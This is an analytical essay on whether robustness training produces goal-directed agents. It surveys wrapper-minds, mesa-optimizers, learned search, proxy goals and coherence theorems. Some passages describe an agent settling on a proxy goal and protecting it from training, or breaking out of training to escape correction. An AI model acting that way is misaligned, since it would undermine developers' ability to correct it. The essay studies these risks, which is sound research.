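# Whether training for robustness across varied environments selects for general, goal-directed agents

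## The question and the terms it needs

Training for robustness means training a machine-learning system on many versions of a task so that it keeps working when conditions change. A developer may train a walking robot in thousands of simulated worlds that differ in friction, lighting and the weight of the robot's limbs, a technique called domain randomisation. Another may train a language model on programming, mathematics and web browsing in a single run. Researchers disagree about what kind of system this produces. Some argue that, with enough variation, only a system that models its surroundings, plans, and pursues the same goal everywhere can keep scoring well. Others argue that the training usually produces either a system that is insensitive to whatever varied or a bundle of habits that each belong to one context, and that neither amounts to agency.

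Developers mostly want robustness for ordinary engineering reasons. If variation in training environments alone selects for agents with goals, a developer who asks only for reliability gets agency as well. That would matter for arguments about catastrophic risk, many of which start from agency. The forum post *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reduces one such argument to two premises: transformative AI systems will be agents, and agents of that kind will seek power. If training for robustness does select for agents, that would largely establish the first premise. Otherwise, the premise needs other support, for instance that developers build agents on purpose.

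### What training on varied environments maximises

A policy, written π, is a rule that takes what a system has observed and returns an action. An environment e is everything the policy interacts with during one episode, and the return is the total reward it collects there. Call the expected return V(π, e). Training draws environments from an environment distribution D, which fixes both the set of environments and the probability of meeting each. The averaged objective is then

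J(π) = E[V(π, e)], with e drawn from D.

Environments in this sense can differ in their tasks as well as their physics. *Just Ask for Generalization*, an essay on building general-purpose systems, frames reinforcement learning (training by numerical reward) with the task included in the starting state, so a robot with a million jobs is a robot with a very wide distribution over starting states. The extreme case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as having a distribution over all computable environments and picking actions with high expected reward under that distribution.

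There are at least two serious alternatives to scoring a policy by its average return across environments. The worst-case objective ranks policies by their lowest return in any environment. Minimax regret is based on a policy's regret in each environment, which is the best return any policy could achieve there minus the policy's own return. It picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The table gives invented returns for two policies. The average assumes that 90% of training episodes are on the open floor and 5% are in each of the other environments.

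| | Open floor | Maze | Flooded room | Average | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90 | 20 | 10 | 82.5 | 10 | 80 |
| Policy B | 80 | 80 | 0 | 76 | 0 | 20 |
| Best achievable | 100 | 100 | 10 | | | |

The average and the worst case both favour A, but minimax regret favours B. The worst case favours A only because of the flooded room, where no policy can do much. This defect matters in practice. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) point out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary rewarded for lowering a policy's return has an incentive to build unsolvable mazes. Regret gives the flooded room little weight because even the best policy would gain little there.

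The average is the only one of these criteria that depends on the probabilities. With equal weight on all three environments, A averages 40 and B about 53, and B stays ahead as long as the maze and the flooded room each make up more than one episode in seven. The description "trained on varied environments" is therefore not very informative without the weight given to the unusual environments. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that domain randomisation normally maximises the average, and calls this potentially unacceptable where safety depends on environments that carry little weight in it.

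Reweighting the environments does not always fix the averaged objective, either. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five environments. One policy scores 75 in all of them. Five others each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, which is different for each policy. Under any weighting, at least one of these five policies averages 80 or more, so the averaged objective never picks the policy that never fails, whereas minimax regret does. More generally, Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret chooses a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists and the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) identify a weakness of minimax regret: once the policy has reached the regret bound everywhere, the adversary offers only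 environments where regret cannot fall further, and learning stalls even though the policy could still improve in others.

### How training selects, and what it finds

Gradient-based training usually adjusts a single network rather than choosing among many, as the word "selects" might suggest. At each step, the training program samples a batch of environments, runs the current policy in them and records the returns. It then estimates the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters would raise the average return fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in that direction. In the most common family of methods, this makes actions more probable when high returns followed them.

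*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes the same process in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside a system that influence its actions. In its example, grabbing trash earns reward, so training strengthens a circuit that makes grabbing more likely when trash is in view. Because reward depends only on behaviour, it cannot favour a planner over a set of habits unless the two act differently somewhere in training. If they act the same, which one emerges depends on what the essay calls implicit priors, such as what earlier training left behind, how few parameters a pattern needs, and how fast it runs.

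Much of the theory in this area concerns the best policy. Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, introduced that term for results about what kinds of agent a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments, and he allows that such a theorem may describe only a property of optima, without mentioning the process. But training stops short of the optimum. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, model it as returning an arbitrary policy whose average return is within a small threshold ε of the best. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and some kind of environment has total probability α. A policy's behaviour in those environments can change J by at most α. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that acts perfectly everywhere else and fails completely there still counts as a solution. With α at 1% and ε at 2%,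 the averaged objective puts no effective pressure on behaviour in that 1%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply this reasoning to policies that pursue the wrong goal, but the arithmetic covers any failure, including a failure to plan. It shows only that such a policy is possible, and how likely training is to find it depends on the priors.

Limited exploration widens the gap, because a gradient estimate can reinforce only actions that the policy has tried. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many language models finish reinforcement learning without learning to cheat in ways that would have earned reward, because they never happened to try them.

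Someone who believes that training selects for agency can answer any counterexample by saying that the environments were not diverse enough or the optimiser was too weak. A commenter on the forum post *In defense of wrapper minds* objects that this makes the claim a tautology: if you select hard enough to get a system that pursues the training objective R, the reward by which training updates it, you will get one. The objection seems right about a claim defended this way. To be informative, the claim must specify beforehand how much variation is enough and how close to the optimum training must come. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closer to this than most, since his theorems assume low average regret on a specified family of tasks rather than an optimal policy. He is also explicit that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks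 never test.

### Insensitivity, competence and goal-directedness

People who argue about robustness and agency tend to conflate three properties, though a system can have one without the others. A system is insensitive to perturbation if its output stays the same when its input changes in ways that should not matter, as when a camera system still recognises a stop sign in fog. It is generally competent if it achieves high return across many different environments. Competence often requires sensitivity, since a car has to brake earlier on ice than on dry road, and a system that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly insensitive but useless. A system is goal-directed if it steers towards some outcome.

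Goal-directedness can refer to an agent's behaviour or to its internal workings. Behaviour is goal-directed when it steers many different situations towards the same kind of outcome. A thermostat does this in a small way, bringing a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window or guests fill the room. A more impressive example is *E. coli*, which swims up a sugar gradient towards the source. In AXRP's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth discusses this example and notes that the working models of the cell are simple dynamical systems with occasional feedback loops, and that nobody knows how to read off a goal or a model of the world from them.

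Agent structure is an internal arrangement of a world model, planning and a represented goal. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a report from a 2024 research project on whether agent behaviour implies agent structure, describes how these parts might fit together. The world model starts without information about which world the agent is in and updates as observations arrive. The planning module finds candidate actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and the representation of values determines which outcome is chosen. The thermostat has none of these parts. Neither does the report's example of a maze-solver that keeps to the left-hand wall, though it gets through every maze without loops, which is a kind of general competence. The report also notes that for any well-performing policy there could be a giant look-up table with the same behaviour, listing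 an action for every possible sequence of observations.

The difference matters in practice because training shows only behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that different motivations can produce nearly identical behaviour in training but lead to very different outcomes in deployment.

For systems with agent structure, it matters where the goal comes from. A route planner more or less satisfies the structural definition, since it has a map, compares routes by predicted travel time and chooses one. But its goal comes from the driver, who types in a destination, and each new destination replaces the last. The planner is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as input and acts to achieve it. *Just Ask for Generalization* recommends building such policies by training on many goals and then asking for the one you want.

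A fixed goal is one that a system holds in every context, whatever anyone asks it to do. Someone determined to become a judge, for example, keeps that aim through every job and every favour for other people, and considers it when deciding whether to move to another city. The would-be judge also follows directions and finishes assigned work, often very well, so a record of completed requests does not distinguish a fixed goal from a goal-conditioned policy. To tell them apart, one would need to see what the system does when a request conflicts with the suspected goal.

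### The chain of inference

The strong "yes" answer is that varied training by itself produces agents with a fixed goal. The usual argument for this has five inferences, and each can fail even when everything before it holds.

1. From varied training to invariant features. A feature is invariant if its relation to the right action is the same in every environment, and spurious if that relation changes. Variation penalises reliance on a spurious feature only in proportion to the weight of the environments where the feature misleads. Policy A in the table could be relying on one that works on the open floor and fails in the maze.

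2. From invariant features to an adaptive policy, which uses its history to infer which environment it is in and changes its behaviour accordingly. A sign-reader that goes by shape and ignores colour uses an invariant feature and has no need to adapt. It is a fixed policy, responding to the current observation in the same way everywhere.

3. From an adaptive policy to a world model, meaning information in the system from which the effects of actions can be predicted. A braking system that registers one skid and then brakes gently for the rest of the trip has adapted. All it carries is a rough estimate of grip, which supports very few predictions.

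4. From a world model to planning. A commuter can know the whole street map and still drive the usual road out of habit. A network may likewise contain enough information to predict what its actions would do, while heuristics (learned rules that work in some contexts without computing consequences) choose the actions.

5. From planning to a fixed goal. The route planner plans all day without one. Even where a fixed goal does form, it may be a proxy goal, one that agrees with R in training and can diverge from it outside.

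Someone who gives each of five inferences an 80% chance, conditional on the ones before it, should give the whole chain about a 33% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a person can find every step plausible and still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

An argument can start partway along the chain. Nayebi's theorems, for example, derive predictive internal state directly from low regret, without a premise about features. Developers can also add a link by hand, by giving a robot a search procedure or writing a standing objective into a language model's instructions. Such a system may well be an agent, and a dangerous one, but the planning or goal its developers supplied is not evidence that variation selected for it.

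## The case that varied environments produce agents with one fixed goal

Thane Ruthenis's *In defense of wrapper minds* makes the most direct argument for a "yes". A wrapper-mind has one fixed goal. All its knowledge, skills and short-term aims sit inside an outer loop that picks whatever best serves that goal, much as a wrapper in programming encloses other code. The would-be judge would be a wrapper-mind only if they valued friends, food and music solely as steps towards becoming a judge.

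Ruthenis claims that any sufficiently strong agent produced by repeated local correction, whether by gradient descent or by evolution, will explicitly represent the training objective R and pursue nothing else. Ruthenis concedes that pursuing R explicitly is slow, that habits suited to one environment often work just as well and much faster, and that a calculator does arithmetic perfectly without pursuing anything. Ruthenis also accepts that shard theory, on which training builds a collection of context-dependent drives, describes a real stage in an agent's development. The claim is that training pushes agents towards pursuing R alone, though the process may stop halfway, as Ruthenis thinks it did with humans. Ruthenis does not predict clean wrapper-minds in practice, or that gradient descent will instil exactly the goal a developer wants.

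### Why habits stop being enough

The argument that the agent will pursue R runs roughly as follows.

1. Any set of heuristics steers, in effect, towards some proxy for R.
2. If the environments are diverse enough, the proxy comes apart from R in at least one of them.
3. The system scores badly there, and training changes it.
4. Only a system aimed at R itself scores well everywhere, so training keeps pushing towards such a system.

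In the discussion below the post, Ruthenis illustrates this with a boat-racing game in which training rewards winning. Some episodes might move the race into space or replace the keyboard with realistic controls. In others, the system might have to design the fastest boat, or train the pilot instead of steering. A habit of hugging the inside of each bend soon becomes useless. These episodes have winning in common, so the system that keeps scoring works out what winning means in each case and how to achieve it.

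Premise 2 is too weak as stated, because a single odd environment that appears once in a million episodes barely affects an averaged objective. The argument is stronger if there are many rare environments. Suppose 200 odd environments each make up 0.1% of episodes, and the system's habits fail in all of them. A new habit that fixes one environment raises the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, while a general method for working out what to do could raise it by up to 20. Training therefore favours a general solution much more when there are many rare environments than when there is only one.

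The argument also doesn't fully justify the word "only" in step 4. A training run is finite, and for any finite list of environments some proxy agrees with R on the whole list, such as "win races of the types seen so far". This holds even if every proxy differs from R in some environment. Ruthenis expects the surviving proxies to move closer to R as variety grows. Critics dispute this and add that a system can score well by R without representing R at all.

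### The memory argument

When pressed on what "diverse enough" means, Ruthenis said that environments are diverse enough when the heuristics they require do not all fit in the agent's limited memory. The agent then has to produce new heuristics, so training has to build something that generates them. This definition is an improvement because it specifies the required variety without mentioning the conclusion, which avoids the charge of tautology. It also commits Ruthenis only to a generator of some kind, which might be a fixed wrapper or might emerge from a collection of shards. Ruthenis expects something more convoluted than either.

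An agent that memorizes a route for every situation can quickly run out of memory. Suppose a robot has to leave a building with k internal doors, each either open or locked on a given day, and the robot knows which. There are 2^k possible situations, so a table with a route for each one needs 1,024 entries for 10 doors, about a million for 20, and about 1.1 trillion for 40. Training could not fill the last table even with enough memory, since seeing every situation would take about 35,000 years at one per second. A planner needs only a list of which rooms each door connects, with one line per door, and a search routine whose length does not depend on the number of doors.

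A lookup table, which stores a separate answer for every situation, cannot cope with a world where many features combine freely. But a lookup table is the weakest alternative to a planner. Neural networks can also learn compact rules. If the building's corridors form no loops, the robot can follow a wall, and if only the front door ever matters, a one-line rule is enough. A planner should therefore be compared with the shortest heuristic that does the job, and which of the two is shorter depends on the building.

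Running time matters as well as memory. Finding a route past 40 doors is quick, but for many planning problems the running time of a short search program can also grow exponentially. The number of entries also has no bearing on the robot's goal, because the exit is an input to the search routine, which would work equally well with the kitchen.

### Why training might produce a planner

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argue that training can produce a system that plans, without assuming that the system aims at R. They introduce the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The search for good behaviour can happen during training or when the system runs, and their model compares how much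 computation each takes.

The model measures this work in bits, with one bit for each halving of the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend. The environment comes in N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a system that can do x bits of search when it runs costs f(x) bits of training. What remains goes into tuning the system's behaviour directly, and training has to divide that among all N instances. The search needs no dividing, because the system can apply all of it to whichever instance it is in. Each instance therefore receives

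(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and training is assumed to choose the x that makes this largest. The best x is the point at which one more bit of search costs N bits of training, as long as the budget stretches that far. The table below uses invented values, P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Instances (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
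| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

In the model, the system hardly relies on search with 10 instances and relies on it entirely with 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. For robustness training, the most important assumption concerns N, which counts the distinct policies the environments require. A thousand mazes that can all be solved by wall-following count as one instance, as do a thousand simulators that differ only in floor colour. A developer can therefore add a great deal of variety in the everyday sense without raising N. The model also assumes that the effort needed to build a searcher doesn't depend on N, on the grounds that search works in much the same way wherever a system applies it. Finally, it assumes that training raises the lowest performance across instances,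 whereas training on average performance may put most of the tuning into the common ones.

Their other argument is that training tends to favour simple policies, and a search procedure compresses a long list of behaviours into a short program. For a long and complicated maze, a program that lists every turn is longer than a program that can solve any maze. A strong enough bias towards short programs could therefore produce a general maze-solver from training on a single maze. In this argument, the bias towards simplicity is the main reason search emerges, and variety helps mainly by lengthening the list that a policy without search would have to store.

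Hubinger and colleagues describe conditions that make this more or less likely. Gradient descent has to reach the planner through small changes that roughly keep improving the score, and a partly formed planner may not improve it at all. A penalty on running time favours heuristics computed in advance. They expected tuned heuristics to be favoured in many systems of 2019, which used far more computation in training than in operation. That balance has since shifted for language models, which developers now often let compute at length before answering. They also expected search to be easier to learn for systems that can store intermediate results and return to them.

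### Why search need not be slow

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2022), defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. For example, a route-finder planning a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle breaks it into smaller problems, such as Los Angeles to Sacramento, and runs the same procedure on each. Wentworth is responding to a common reason for doubting learned search, which is that enumerating plans and rejecting the bad ones is hopelessly slow. He argues that good planners mostly use other methods.

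It also uses heuristics to decide which smaller problems to work on, and there are general ways to generate these heuristics. One is to drop most of a problem's constraints and solve the easier version. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest way out is a straight line, so straight-line distance to the exit is a rough guide to which corridor to try. Someone planning a shopping trip may first look only for free time, and work out later how to get the frozen food home. Such heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. Looking for free time first also helps a busy person plan a holiday or a meeting.

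This weakens the contrast between heuristics and planning, since a planner can make and use heuristics. Wentworth expects training to find such a planner, again because it is compact. If a policy needs fewer parameters, more of the network's parameters are free to take any value. The policy then occupies a larger share of the space of possible networks, so training is more likely to find it.

In the comments, Ivan Vendrov disputes this step, arguing that gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, favours small parameters rather than short programs. Vendrov adds that if most of the parameters in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were free, engineers should be able to shrink such models by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they managed about a factor of two before performance collapsed. Lucius Bushnaq replies that having half the directions free would already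 make a policy a very large target, and that free directions need not match individual parameters that could be deleted. Bushnaq also describes mathematical work in progress that ties the size of the target to the number of independent features a network uses, which is a kind of complexity but perhaps not program length. The exchange doesn't settle the matter, and this is a real weakness because so much of the case rests on compactness. Vendrov still came away substantially more inclined to expect learned search, because of the heuristic generators.

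In the same comments, Ruthenis suggests a selection pressure that does not depend on compactness. Agents in the real world often face problems whose answers they could not have memorised, and when failure is fatal, only those that can work out an answer survive. Wentworth agreed that this was an important omission. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is training on a stream of environments that never repeats, where an agent that fails gets a low score rather than dying.

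None of this favours a fixed goal. The recursion works because the procedure can take Sacramento as its destination as easily as Seattle, which makes it a natural core for a goal-conditioned policy. Wentworth sees this as an opportunity for alignment, since researchers who found where the procedure takes in its goal might be able to replace that goal. The prediction is also hard to test. The forum post *Searching for Search* points out that researchers have clear examples of search but no good account of the general class, which seems much larger than the examples suggest, so a trained network might be running a search that nobody would recognise.

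### What might make the goal broad

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the most developed argument for expecting goals that extend across tasks. It focuses on policies that plan towards an internally represented goal, especially one with a broad scope, meaning that it applies over long periods, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations.

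They say very broad training data might produce such goals, but they think generalisation beyond the fine-tuning data is the more likely source. On their account, networks that generalise well do so because they represent the world in robust, high-level terms, and a goal framed in those terms would carry over to new situations. Their example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. Simplicity may also favour broader goals, since "follow instructions" is a simpler goal than "follow instructions in English".

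The French example is decent evidence that a learned behaviour can spread beyond its training data. It is weaker evidence about the effect of variety, because the ability to understand French came from earlier training on internet text. The example also fits a goal-conditioned policy about as well as a fixed goal of obedience, since each instruction supplies a new objective. Ngo and colleagues assume that goal-directed planning will become much more extensive, partly because it makes efficient use of limited data. They do not claim to have shown that existing networks have internal goals.

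Ngo and colleagues propose the heuristic that, all else equal, training is more likely to instil a goal in a policy the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. A wider range of tasks removes many accidental correlations, but some could survive because they hold in almost every task. For example, so many tasks require resources that training might reinforce acquiring them as a goal in itself. In that case, more variety could strengthen a goal other than R. Ngo and colleagues also allow that a policy may have several goals, some of them in conflict, so the claim that it will have only one needs separate support.

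### Whether scarcity leaves only one goal

Ruthenis argues from scarcity that an agent that pursues R will come to pursue only R. Training will sometimes put the agent in an environment where resources are barely sufficient or success is unlikely. Any resources the agent uses for another goal in such an environment make failure more likely, so training weakens that goal in proportion to how much it distracts the agent. Because the agent cannot know when such an episode is coming, the safest policy, on this argument, is always to gather as many resources as possible and use them all for R.

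Suppose the boat in the race has picked up a habit of sailing a loop before heading for the finish. If faster wins get more reward, training reinforces shorter loops, and the loop should shrink until it disappears. A commenter on *In defense of wrapper minds* agrees with this in theory but says real training never converges.

The argument requires episodes in which a small distraction makes the agent fail. Suppose an agent has 100 minutes for a task that it either passes or fails, and it spends 5 of them on something else. It still passes if the task takes 60 minutes, and it would have failed anyway if the task takes 110. The distraction changes the result only for tasks that take more than 95 minutes and at most 100. If 3% of episodes fall in that range, spread evenly across it, the distraction lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points. Once training has cut the distraction to one minute,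 it causes failure in only 0.6% of episodes, and that loss may well be too small for training to remove. If every task can be done in an hour, training puts no pressure on the agent to drop even the 5-minute distraction.

Graded rewards change this. If the score depends on speed or output, wasted time lowers it in every episode, however easy the task. A developer who trains a system to maximise profit therefore applies much more of this pressure than one who trains it to pass software tests.

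Even frequent scarcity does not rule out a second goal that the agent pursues only when it has time to spare. An employee who reads novels only after finishing the day's report never misses a deadline because of them. Ruthenis's point about uncertainty is a good reply to part of this, because a report can turn out to be longer than it looked, and an hour of reading in the morning may then make the employee miss the deadline. But reading after the report is done still doesn't affect the deadline. Tight pass-or-fail episodes therefore seem to select for agents that put R ahead of other goals, which is a much weaker result than having no other goals. The stronger result requires a reward that keeps rising with extra effort.

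The coherence theorems, which Wentworth treats as an example in *Selection Theorems*, are the basis for a different argument for a single goal. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some. According to the theorems, any undominated strategy for choosing among bets is equivalent to maximising expected utility with one utility function and one probability distribution. The usual illustration is someone who will pay a little to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice, and juice for tea, and who can repeat the cycle until their money runs out. Training environments that offered such trades would penalise circular preferences, whatever R was.

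Wentworth himself thinks that neither the assumptions nor the conclusion of the theorems quite fit real agents. The theorems assume that the possible outcomes are given and that the agent affects the world only through its bets. They show only that an undominated agent behaves as if it had a utility function, and it may not contain one.

The conclusion also weakens when the agent has internal state, which lets its choices depend on its history. *Selection Theorems* describes a result showing that an undominated agent of this kind need only be Pareto optimal over several utility functions, meaning that it cannot do better by one without doing worse by another. A delivery robot that refuses any change that worsens either its speed or its safety can meet this condition without reducing the two to a single scale. Adaptive policies have internal state by definition, so the relevant theorem allows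 several goals for the systems that varied training is most likely to turn into agents.

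## The case that robustness does not produce agency

Some critics think a robust system often needs no model, plan or goal. Others accept that varied training can produce a planner, but doubt that it will pursue one fixed goal.

### Simple rules that cope with enormous variety

The clearest example of robustness without agency is the left-hand wall-follower from Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. A loop-free maze branches like a tree. A walker that keeps its left hand on the wall follows each branch to its dead end and comes back out, so it walks each corridor at most twice before it reaches the exit. It needs no map and no memory of where it has been. The rule works in every loop-free maze, of which there are 100,352 on a 4-by-4 grid of cells and more than 10^42 on a 10-by-10 grid. If only reaching the exit counts, training on more loop-free mazes would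 never create a need for a better policy.

The wall-following rule fails in mazes with loops, because a walker whose hand is on a free-standing block of wall keeps circling it. Adding loops to the training mazes would therefore push the policy to change, but not necessarily towards planning. The Pledge algorithm, for example, gets a walker from the inside of any maze to the outside using only a compass and a running total of turns. The walker heads in a preferred direction until it meets a wall, then follows the wall and counts its turns. It leaves the wall once it faces the preferred direction and its left and right turns cancel out.

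Both rules can take very long routes, so a planner does better than they do if every step lowers the score. Even then, the planner needs a map, or enough visits to the same maze to make one. The amount of variation between environments therefore seems to matter less than what varies and what the score rewards.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a broader argument in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). Robots at the time usually built an internal model of the room, planned a path through it and then carried out the plan. Brooks instead connected sensors to motors through layers of simple behaviours. In one of his robots, the lowest layer steered away from nearby obstacles, a second made the robot wander, and a third picked out distant places and headed for them. The robots moved around ordinary rooms while people walked through, and Brooks concluded that explicit models mostly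 get in the way at this level of intelligence.

A changing environment can count against having a model, which reverses the usual argument about variety. If someone moves a chair, a robot with a stored map has to detect the error and correct the map, whereas a robot that reacts to its latest sonar reading just steers round the chair. Brooks also held that observers read purpose into such behaviour. Someone watching the reactive robot might say that it was exploring the building, although none of its components represents that aim.

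Brooks designed the layers himself, so his robots show that competence is possible without a central model, but not that training would produce it. Reacting to the world also works only while the sensors can detect the relevant facts. A robot facing two identical doors, only one of which leads to the loading bay, needs some record of what lies behind them. Ruthenis can accept all of this, having conceded that simple environments need only good habits, so the dispute is about richer environments.

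### What selection on behaviour leaves open

A commenter on *In defense of wrapper minds* separates how an agent makes decisions from what it pursues. An agent might be a wrapper-mind whose single goal is merely correlated with R, or a bundle of competing control loops with no single goal. Either could score as well in training as a wrapper-mind that pursues R.

Ruthenis replied that the claim about behaviour is also a claim about structure, because to keep pursuing R across enough different environments, an agent must contain something that identifies R and redirects everything else when its habits lead it away from R. A commenter answered that the useful parts of a wrapper-mind, such as those for recalling what won similar games, making deductions and staying alive, could exist inside an agent with a very different top level. The two agents would act alike in training, so the conclusion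 that training yields a wrapper-mind needs a further premise about which structures training tends to produce.

Wentworth and Hubinger et al. both supply a premise of that kind in their arguments from compactness, but those arguments rely less on variety than Ruthenis's original argument does.

Ruthenis describes training as a search for minds that need no further correction, and expects it to find R-pursuers. But an agent whose context-dependent motives lead it to win the chess episodes and cross the room in the room-crossing episodes needs no correction either. An agent that stops exploring, or breaks out of the training process, also escapes correction. Ruthenis replied that an agent with context-dependent motives is a wrapper-mind for all practical purposes if those motives always steer it towards R, and that otherwise it scores worse and training will move it closer to R as long as a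 series of small improvements leads there.

The first half of this dilemma is too strong, because the motives only have to agree with R in the training environments, and "always" covers many other environments. The second half depends on whether the small improvements exist.

A subtler version of the tautology objection also remains. Ruthenis treats real training as an approximation to an ideal process that has full diversity and no remaining errors, and that would produce an agent that always pursues R. A commenter asks why real training should be compared to this ideal rather than another.

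Training in more environments may determine R exactly, but the agent can store that information in its world model without changing its goals. A student, for example, can know exactly what the examiners reward and still care only about leaving school. What happens in the limit of many environments is also irrelevant if training never gets near that limit. In the commenter's example, the agent might need a trillion episodes to learn to pursue R, but it settles on another goal in the first million and learns to protect it.

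### Whether small steps lead to an R-pursuer

Reward strengthens only what the agent tries, so early bad luck can have lasting effects. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to a large but distant reward. Its first few trips left went badly, so it values that path at −1 and the right path at 2, and it now turns right. When it strays left by accident, it soon doubles back, so it rarely gets the experience that would correct its estimate.

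A commenter gives a more extreme hypothetical case. Engineers take a version of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that was trained to play chess well and give it a new reward, which it earns only by sending its king out unprotected in front of enemy pawns. The program has learned to keep its king safe, so it almost never earns the reward, and training has almost nothing to reinforce.

Another commenter imagines a reward function R that gives a high reward for taking drugs. If a system never tries drugs, training does not reinforce taking them, however high the reward. To guarantee an agent that pursues R, training would have to make the agent try every kind of rewarded behaviour repeatedly. This seems to me the strongest of the reachability objections, because an agent can act the same way across varied environments, for example by turning right at a thousand different forks, and learn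 nothing about the alternative.

Human evolution offers a rough analogy. People evolved the ability to plan for almost any goal. A mutation that made their planning always serve their genetic fitness might have spread if it had arisen, but a commenter suspects that no small genetic change could have this effect.

Ruthenis replies first that an agent must have explored widely to become generally capable, because otherwise it would never have found strategies as strange as inventing technology. The second reply is that a stray aim cannot grow more sophisticated by itself. Suppose an agent steering a racing boat has come to value sailing elegant loops, but its reward depends only on the race. Elegant loops earn no more reward than clumsy ones, so training never makes the agent better at them. Ruthenis infers that an agent with a stray aim either stagnates or improves only in ways that serve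 the reward.

That inference requires reward to be the only source of learning. A commenter doubts that training on reward alone could produce a very capable agent, since the agent would learn only on the rare occasions when it succeeded by chance. More realistic agents also learn from prediction errors and from estimates of their own progress, which can improve skills whether or not those skills currently serve R. Ruthenis admitted not having considered such setups, and called it a crux whether an agent can soon learn to improve by its own standards. A "yes", Ruthenis said, would favour shard theory. Language models do not fit the reward-only picture well, since they learn a great deal by predicting text before they receive any reward.

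### When there is too much variation

A commenter also suggests that heavy randomisation could stop stable motives from forming, because the updates keep pulling the policy in different directions. Suppose heading for bright areas raises the success rate by 10 percentage points in half the environments and lowers it by 10 in the rest. The average update to this habit is zero, but each batch strengthens or weakens the habit depending on which environments are in the batch.

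Randomisation removes unreliable habits and leaves whatever helps everywhere, which a defender of Ruthenis's position could welcome. But an aim of winning helps only if the agent can tell what winning involves. If cues from earlier environments still indicate how to win, the agent can rely on those cues directly. If randomisation has made them useless, an agent that wants to win knows no more than any other about how to do it, and has to find out by trial and error what earns reward.

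I don't think this difficulty rules out the claim that robustness produces agency. There may be environments where each cue is weak and the agent has to combine many of them, and a general idea of winning could help. But a defender of the claim would have to show that training environments are often like that, and simply adding more variation could overshoot those conditions.

### A generator of heuristics can be a tool

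There was little resistance to Ruthenis's revised claim that when environments are too varied for stored heuristics, training has to build something that generates new ones. The disagreement is about what directs this generator. Ruthenis thinks it must have control over the stored heuristics, so that it can suppress or rewrite them when conditions change.

A commenter asks why a collection of context-dependent motives couldn't call the generator when needed, store the new heuristics and carry on. The agent might have a learned habit of working out a way back to familiar ground whenever its surroundings look strange. That habit would both start the generator and set its task. nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, similarly describes human abilities as general tools that people can use for many different goals. On this view, the tools work without a fixed goal directing them.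 Wentworth's route-finder, which accepts any destination, would fit an agent with a fixed goal or one without.

Ruthenis replies that training improves the generator and the habits of using it together. In one episode, the agent uses the generator to find better ways to win the race, and in another, to find better ways to sail loops. Only the first use leads to more reward, so training strengthens both the generator and the habit of using it for racing. After many episodes, the generator is fully general, but the agent uses it only to win the race.

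But in varied environments, many different requests lead to reward. The agent may need to build a faster boat in one episode and train a pilot in another, and reward strengthens both requests. A habit of asking for a faster boat whenever there are boat parts around can earn as much reward as reasoning from "I must win" every time, and it takes less computation. Ruthenis accepts that the agent may request boat designs if it does so by reasoning about what will help it win, but the dispute is over whether it has to reason that way.

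A commenter gives two reasons to doubt that training favors an agent that starts every decision by working out what would help it win. First, once the agent is trying to design a fast boat, thinking about the race may only distract it. Second, early in training the agent will be bad at working out what would help it win in a strange environment, so it might do worse than an agent that starts by exploring, and training would then discourage the approach. Ruthenis allows that an agent might gather information before it settles on an aim.

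During the exchange, Ruthenis narrowed the original post's claim. The new version was roughly that if an agent learns only from rewards at the end of episodes, it either stops improving or comes to steer towards something close to the natural goal behind R, such as winning the race, in any environment. A commenter was somewhat sceptical of this version but did not strongly disagree. Ruthenis still maintained that such behaviour requires a matching structure inside the agent.

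### An agent trained on thousands of games

The thread's best test case for that last claim is an imagined agent trained on so many games that it can win games it has never seen. Ruthenis suggests that the agent might explore a new game and build a model of its rules. Some component would then take this model and output a goal for the game, and the agent would plan towards that goal. Ruthenis argues that this component must contain a general representation of something like winning, because it finds suitable goals even in unfamiliar games, which a stored list of goals would not cover.

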